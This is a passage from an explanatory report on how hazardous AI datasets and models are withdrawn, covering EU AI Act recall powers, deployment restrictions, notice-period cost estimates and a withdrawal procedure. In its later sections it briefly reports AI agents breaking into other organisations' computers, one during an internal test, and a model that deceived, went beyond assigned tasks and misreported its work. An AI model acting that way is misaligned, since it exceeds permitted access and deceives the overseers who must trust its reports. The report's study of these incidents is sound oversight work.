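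These counts show that use continued, but not whether withdrawal reduced it. As with retracted papers, finding that out would require a comparison with similar datasets that were not withdrawn.

The creators also did little to tell people to stop using the data. Microsoft replaced the MS-Celeb-1M website with filler text and told a reporter that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". Replacing the website also removed the dataset's licence, which prohibited people from passing on the data. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through an official channel.

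Creators often withdraw datasets without saying why. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of six prominent dataset withdrawals in which three creators gave no reason. It recommends that hosting sites keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, explaining why it was withdrawn and what users should do. The website Papers with Code did something similar for Tiny Images, a dataset with offensive content, by warning on its page that the creators had retracted it and that nobody should use it. A notice like this can't stop anyone from using the data, but peer reviewers can cite it when a paper does.

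### A sign that use may fade

One later search suggests that use of MS-Celeb-1M declined. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it, 20 of which were still available. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022 and concluded that the number was falling.

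The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues first searched GitHub for the dataset's name and found no machine learning system that used it. They then searched Google for the name and the word "GitHub" and found 13 repositories, including the four. A project can easily use a face recognition model without mentioning its training data, and this search would miss such a project. The two teams also counted different things, since Peng and colleagues looked specifically for repositories that offered trained models.

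Chen and colleagues' study also has a somewhat better figure. Of 116 machine learning systems on GitHub, 6 (about 5 percent) used a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. Without an earlier figure from the same kind of sample, this can't show a trend.

### LAION-5B and its cleaned replacement

LAION-5B is a list of about five billion links to images on the web, with a caption for each. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Its creators took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found that some links led to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, they released Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out the identified links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps.

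A list of links to images is in one respect easier to withdraw than a set of weights. If a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy of the list, but people who have already downloaded the image still have it.

Researchers also have a reason to switch to the cleaned version of LAION-5B, because it can do nearly everything the original did. Microsoft offered no such replacement for MS-Celeb-1M. But releasing a new dataset doesn't change models already trained on the old one. This includes any versions of Midjourney and Google's Imagen still in use that were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

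Similar datasets were also available. CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion links and captions, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same archive of the web. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including about half a million times in October 2024, though one person can account for many downloads. CommonPool's creators filtered out sexual images, so the overlap doesn't mean that it contains the same illegal material. But a person whose private photograph was in LAION-5B may have to ask for its removal more than once.

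### Is partial removal worth the trouble?

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call the main objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. On this view, a company gains little by taking precautions with its own model if people can already get a dangerous one. They reply that this ignores the value of reducing harm without eliminating it. They also point out that a few open-weight models and websites account for most AI-generated sexual video, so the decisions of the companies behind them affect a large share of the misuse.

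Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on largely unfiltered images from the web, then removed sexual images from the training data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified copies of each version on Civitai.

| Version | First released | Modified models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | 37,075 | 49 |
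| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 69 |

Users could have trained version 2 to produce sexual images, but few did. This suggests that an obstacle can matter even when determined people can get around it.

The raw numbers exaggerate the filter's effect, though, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The table implies that version 1 had about 75,700 other modified models (37,075 / 0.49), about 80 times as many as version 2's 930 (186 / 0.20). The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity, but users also complained that version 2 was bad at imitating artists.

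More importantly for withdrawals, people who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. They took the easiest route rather than giving up. If a website deletes one of several similar models, most of that model's users will probably switch to another.

The same history weakens the hope that hazardous models fade away as better ones appear. That does happen when the newer model suits the same people. On the 4chan board, about two thirds of the videos came from Wan, a model family first released in 2025. But a safer model is no improvement for someone who wants the unsafe behaviour. Stable Diffusion and its XL version still accounted for 42 percent of the board's fully synthetic images in early 2026, two and a half years after the newer of the two came out. (Cui and colleagues relied on a commercial detector's best guess at which model had made each image, so the shares are approximate.)

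Removal probably has more effect on people who can't run a model themselves. According to Cui and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and Wan 2.1 needs one with 24. Many people don't have such a card, so they depend on tools that run on a company's computers. The company can switch those tools off, as a provider does with a hosted model.

Hugging Face hosts many such tools, which it calls Spaces. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested Hugging Face's nine most popular image-editing tools with a photograph of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Stan reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) that only 3 percent of the tools in the wider audit had any moderation. Two days later, a US senator sent the company a letter asking how it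 had reviewed such tools before letting the public use them (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. Unlike a hash, a test of what a tool does can catch altered copies and disguised names.

Yet people without the equipment can ask someone who has it. On the 4chan board, a small group of users fulfilled other people's requests, and the most active of them produced 780 of the 24,105 images and videos in the study. Deletion may prevent little if it discourages many casual users but not the few people who make images for them.

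A ban can also target a method that people no longer need. Civitai banned models that imitate particular people. Making one requires a set of photographs, so most of them imitate celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues found that 56 percent of the material on the board showed people who weren't famous, and deleting every celebrity model would not protect them.

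Deletion also has drawbacks. Peng and colleagues cite the concern that when a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer examine how it affected the systems built on it. This loss is trivial for a model that imitates one actress, but it could be large for a general model with thousands of legitimate users.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hosting sites should focus on keeping harmful models from being published, since deletion comes too late. The spread of WizardLM-2 within hours supports their conclusion. But a site can screen only for hazards it knows about, and some will be discovered after release. Deletion is then most likely to work on an obscure model that few people have saved, whereas the most damaging models tend to be the popular ones, which have the most copies.

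## How should a hazardous AI model be withdrawn, and who can require it?

When a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its provider should usually switch off the dangerous function at once, then give customers some time to stop using the model. How much time depends on how much harm the model does in the meantime. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company recall a general-purpose model, though it doesn't appear to have done so yet. No American agency seems to have a comparable power.

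### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act distinguishes recalls from withdrawals, much as EU consumer product rules do. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a recall is any measure that aims to get an AI system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are the businesses, public bodies and professionals who use a system in their work. Shutting down a hosted system therefore counts as a recall, even though nobody returns anything. In the Act, a "withdrawal" aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

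Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning applications such as ChatGPT, but not the models inside them. The Act lets the Commission ask for the recall of a model but never defines what that means. The definitions also depend on a measure's aim rather than its success, so a company that deleted open weights from its download page could perhaps claim to have recalled them while thousands of copies kept running.

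The Act contains three main routes to a recall, which apply from different dates.

| Route | What it covers | Who starts it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action (Article 20) | High-risk AI systems | The provider | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | General-purpose models | The Commission | August 2, 2026 |
| Supervision of systems (Articles 75 to 75d) | Mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | The Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2026, for duties already in force |

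High-risk systems include safety components in some regulated products and software that screens job applicants. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

That duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duty to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. So a company could sell a hiring tool in 2026, leave its design unchanged, and never come under Article 20.

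*Article 93* of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. The article sets no notice period for users.

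Article 93 uses the word "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as a power to require action. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can withdraw or recall these systems, and can fine a company for each day it ignores an order. National authorities remain responsible for most products that other companies build on the same model. If the talking teddy bear Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, were sold in the EU, a national authority would be responsible for the bear and the Commission for the model.

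The Commission soon began using its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October, the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

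It is unclear how far the powers reach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before release, so an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model might not be covered. The AI Office is also small, and its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

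### American powers and the Italian order of 2023

American agencies can mostly act on AI only when it is part of something they already regulate. The road safety regulator can order the recall of a car with dangerous driving software, and the FDA can do the same for a medical device, but a general chatbot falls into neither category.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' photos, because the company had misled users about how it used the pictures. But the order came through a settlement at the end of an investigation, a process too slow for a model that people are already using to break into computers.

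Italy showed in 2023 that a regulator can get a hosted model switched off quickly under an older law. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting its training data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

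The order took effect quickly because OpenAI only had to block a website. It probably reduced use less than the block suggests. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available. Because the order concerned privacy, a regulator that feared a model's hacking ability would have needed a different legal argument.

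### Five ways to restrict a hosted model

A company has options between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of response to dangers discovered after release.

| Response | What the provider can do | Adopted since? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block some users, or serve only approved ones | By companies |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Widely, but mostly to manage demand |
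| Limit features | Filter answers, stop customers from training the model further, or restrict what it does without supervision | By companies |
| Limit uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing | By companies and in EU law |
| Shut down | Remove the model, cut its power, destroy it, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return | In EU law and some company policies |

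These responses can be combined. In one of the paper's two invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build autonomous agents that nobody had foreseen. Some run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying the attackers and adding safeguards before it raises the limit again.

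The other scenario shows how partial measures can fail. Attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the filters on a hosted one, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the model available only to approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down completely.

Companies have since most visibly adopted limits on who can use a model. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations (Kobie, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, 2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its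 own safety policy. Both companies imposed these limits from the start, which is easier than taking a function away from people who rely on it.

OpenAI also limits features after release. Fast Company Middle East reports that the company uses automatic classifiers that can stop an agent from taking actions it may not have permission to take, though they sometimes pause legitimate work.

The EU now limits some uses of AI systems by law. Since December 2, 2026, for example, the AI Act has prohibited anyone from using an AI system to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. People may still use the same system for lawful purposes.

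Some companies have committed in principle to shutting down unsafe models. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if it could not make a model safe enough, it would take the model offline and replace it with a less capable one. A 2025 EU code of practice calls for signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. California's legislature went further in 2024 and passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, but the governor vetoed it.

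Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to shut models down as more customers came to depend on them. They therefore recommended that providers state in their contracts that a function may be withdrawn, so that customers can arrange an alternative.

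### How much notice should a provider give?

A provider that gives notice leaves the hazard in place while its customers prepare. The expected harm during that time is:

harmful outcomes = requests per day × days of notice × harmful outcomes per request

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, and one request in a million leads to a harmful outcome, such as a successful fraud. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Sixty days' notice then allows 600 frauds:

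10,000,000 × 60 × 0.000001 = 600

Two days' notice would allow only 20 harmful outcomes, but it would break far more of the services that customers have built on the model. To compare the harm with the disruption, suppose each harmful outcome costs its victim $100,000, and the shutdown costs customers $20 million with two days' notice, $5 million with sixty days and $1 million with a year. The table adds the two costs for three models that differ only in how dangerous they are.

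| Harmful outcomes | Two days | Sixty days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion requests (about 4 a year) | $20.0 million | $5.1 million | $1.4 million |
| 1 per 10 million requests (1 a day) | $20.2 million | $11.0 million | $37.5 million |
| 1 per million requests (10 a day) | $22.0 million | $65.0 million | $366.0 million |

A year is best for the first model, sixty days for the second and two days for the third. With these costs, sixty days becomes better than a year once the model causes about one harmful outcome every eight days. Two days becomes better than sixty days once it causes about 2.6 harmful outcomes a day. At 100 a day, the provider should shut the model down at once if doing so costs its customers less than $40 million.

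Restricting the dangerous function first can change the answer. Suppose the provider of the third model can switch off the function on the first day, which prevents 95 percent of the harm and costs customers $1 million. The model then causes one harmful outcome every two days, and the total cost of sixty days' notice is:

60 × 0.5 × $100,000 + $5 million + $1 million = $9 million

That is less than half the cost of shutting down the unrestricted model after two days. But in this example, shutting down after sixty days is better than after two only if the restriction prevents at least about three quarters of the harm.

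A provider knows how many requests it receives but can only guess how many lead to harm. Harmful requests may also increase after the provider announces the withdrawal, if people hurry to use the dangerous function before it is gone. The calculation should count only the harm that a shutdown would prevent, which is less than the total if people can do the same damage with another model.

Disruption is also hard to estimate. Kim's study of GitHub projects gives little reason to think six months' notice works much better than two, so a provider that extends its notice to six months may prolong the danger and gain little.

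Rare catastrophes can justify a fast shutdown even if nobody has yet seen any harm. Suppose each request has a one in a trillion chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Over sixty days, the expected cost is:

10,000,000 × 60 × 0.000000000001 × $1 trillion = $600 million

The chance of a disaster during those sixty days would be only 0.06 percent, so the model would almost certainly look harmless throughout. Yet the expected cost of a disaster in that period would far exceed the $20 million of disruption from giving two days' notice. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a provider facing this kind of hazard has to rely on tests of what the model can do.

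### A procedure for withdrawing a hosted model

Nobody seems to have tested a full procedure for withdrawing a hazardous model. The steps below combine evidence from routine AI shutdowns and other fields with some inference. In an emergency, a provider might have to take most of them on the same day and skip the fifth and sixth.

1. Restrict the dangerous function. The provider blocks it for everyone, or for everyone except a few users it has vetted, before it publishes details that could help attackers. This step is an inference from the calculation above, and there seem to be no controlled studies of how much harm such restrictions prevent.

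2. Close the model to new customers. Each new customer is one more to move later. Britain's phase-out of co-proxamol began this way, but it included other measures, so it doesn't show how much this step achieves alone.

3. Notify resellers and hosts. They have customers whom the provider can't contact. Developers can get GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock as well as from OpenAI, for example, according to The Next Web (2026). There is good evidence that a model can outlive its shutdown this way, as Claude 3 Haiku did on Google Cloud. Abraham and Bucknall also found that hosts often disclose too little about changes to the models they receive from developers. The remedy is an inference: contracts should require hosts to restrict or shut down a hazardous model when its developer does.

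4. Contact account holders directly. The message should list every affected model name, including aliases, and give the danger, the shutdown date and the replacement. Evidence from car seats suggests that direct notice helps, but RetractoBot's emails had no measurable effect, and many developers miss shutdown emails. A provider should therefore also telephone customers whose services could endanger people if they failed.

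5. Put a warning in the model's API responses. Kim suggested this for developers who miss the emails, but didn't test it. Many programs would probably ignore an unfamiliar message, so the warning helps only if monitoring software or a person reads it.

6. Run short trial outages. Software companies such as GitHub have done this before closing older services. A provider might refuse requests for ten minutes one day and for an hour a few days later, at times it has announced. Failures do get developers' attention, as the burst of code changes after three Claude shutdowns showed. It is an inference that a brief failure would have a similar effect, and programs that hide errors would hide this one too. Hospitals and emergency services should be exempt.

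7. Offer a replacement that has passed tests for the same hazard. The evidence for testing is strong, because Samsung replaced dangerous phones with phones that were also dangerous. A provider should also check that common applications still work on the new model, since redirected programs can fail or change their behaviour.

8. Shut the model down on a firm date. The shutdown itself certainly ends use on that provider's service. That the date should be firm is partly an inference, since a final date was only one part of the co-proxamol phase-out. A developer who has seen a provider postpone earlier shutdowns has some reason to wait.

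9. Measure what use remains. The provider should count the accounts that still send requests to the old model, which shows who missed the news, and ask hosts for the number of requests they still answer, which shows actual use. It should also look for the dangerous behaviour in its other models, in case the people responsible have simply moved. These measures follow from the difference between awareness and use, and no provider seems to publish them.

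### Open weights and the decision before release

Few of these steps work for an open-weight model, because its publisher doesn't control the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A publisher can still release a safer version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove copies, but it can't rely on these measures to stop people from using the original model.

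EU law makes some allowance for the problem. When people get around the safeguards against sexual images, the preamble to the July 2026 amendment calls for the provider to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. This is sensible, since a law can't require the return of files that nobody can trace. But it also means that a provider may have less to do after release because it gave up control.

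The decision before release therefore matters most. A company that is unsure about a model could offer it as a hosted service for some months and publish the weights only if no serious hazard appears. This would not reveal every danger, because people with the weights can remove safeguards that a hosted service keeps in place. But the company could shut the model down if a customer found a problem before the weights were published.

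In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell just short of the bar for safety. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond the tasks users had given it without checking with them. Kobie reports that it also failed to tell people what it had and hadn't done.

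The decision had drawbacks. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and keeping it from giving up too easily at obstacles. Customers also missed whatever improvements GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought. But no customer had built anything on the model, so the decision broke no applications and OpenAI had nobody to notify.

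GPT-6.1 Astra was going to be a hosted model, so OpenAI could also have released it and shut it down later. A developer can't shut down a model once its weights are public, but withholding a model is easy to reverse. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then published the weights that November.

Keeping a model private doesn't remove every danger. Someone could steal the weights, and a company that shelves a deceptive model may keep using it for research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

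### Objections to rapid shutdown

A sudden shutdown can hurt people who had nothing to do with the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could cause deaths in some industries. After the valsartan recall, some patients had no replacement drug on record months later, and a hospital whose software stops working may be no better prepared. The best approach is to restrict the hazardous function first and let critical services keep their access for longer. This fails if attackers can take over those services' accounts, as in the paper's second scenario. A hospital or power company that relies on a hosted model therefore needs a tested fallback, such as a simpler model or trained staff, before anything goes wrong.

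Some people will lose a model they are attached to, as many GPT-4o users did, and a provider should count their distress as part of the disruption. That distress can justify a longer wind-down for a model that is merely old. It is a weaker reason to keep a model that helps people make weapons, and in that case the provider could probably remove the dangerous function and leave ordinary conversation available. The hardest case is a model that harms people through the attachment itself. Withdrawing it abruptly could hurt the people the withdrawal is meant to protect, so gradual limits and human support seem better, though there is little evidence on what works.

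When a provider withdraws a model, researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on it. The provider can largely avoid this by keeping the weights and giving approved researchers restricted access, much as Janssen kept cisapride available to certified doctors. Researchers need the exact snapshot they used. Abraham and Bucknall point out that settings that make a model's answers less random don't help if the provider has changed the model but kept its name.

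Keeping a withdrawn model's weights is risky because someone may steal them or a later manager may put the model back on sale. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the model as an option. That is probably excessive for most hazards, since researchers may need the model to find out what went wrong and to check that its successor doesn't have the same fault. Destruction makes more sense if the company can't protect the weights and a thief could do enormous damage with them.

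A shutdown may also drive users to less safe models. Suppose 40 percent of the people misusing a hosted model move to an open-weight model with no safeguards, where they succeed twice as often, and the rest give up. (These figures are invented too.) Harm then falls by only a fifth:

1 − 0.40 × 2 = 0.20

If half of the users moved elsewhere, the shutdown would achieve nothing. That risk is a good reason to restrict a function before closing a whole model, because legitimate customers then have no need to leave. But a provider can seldom know in advance how many users will move, so the risk does not justify doing nothing.

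Competition makes the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues note that a cautious company that withdraws its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If several companies' models have the same dangerous ability, a regulator can prevent this by acting on all of them at once. The Commission could in principle use Article 93 this way within the EU, but it couldn't make a company stop serving customers elsewhere.

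Governments and companies could misuse the power to withdraw models. A government could call a model hazardous because it criticises officials. A company could cite safety when it really wants to save money or push customers towards a more expensive product. Outsiders would struggle to check either claim. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms of service that restrict performance testing, or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage such testing.

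EU law provides some protection against officials misusing their power. Before the AI Office finds that a company's AI system breaks the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it plans to do. The company can see much of the file and challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, and the office must publish the outcome. Article 93 gives much less detail on how the Commission should decide to recall a model.

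These protections take time, which is a problem when a model is doing harm every day. One solution would be an emergency order that takes effect immediately but expires after, say, 30 days unless the regulator publishes its evidence and an independent body agrees. Preserving the weights also lets the provider switch the model back on, as OpenAI did in Italy, if the regulator turns out to be wrong.
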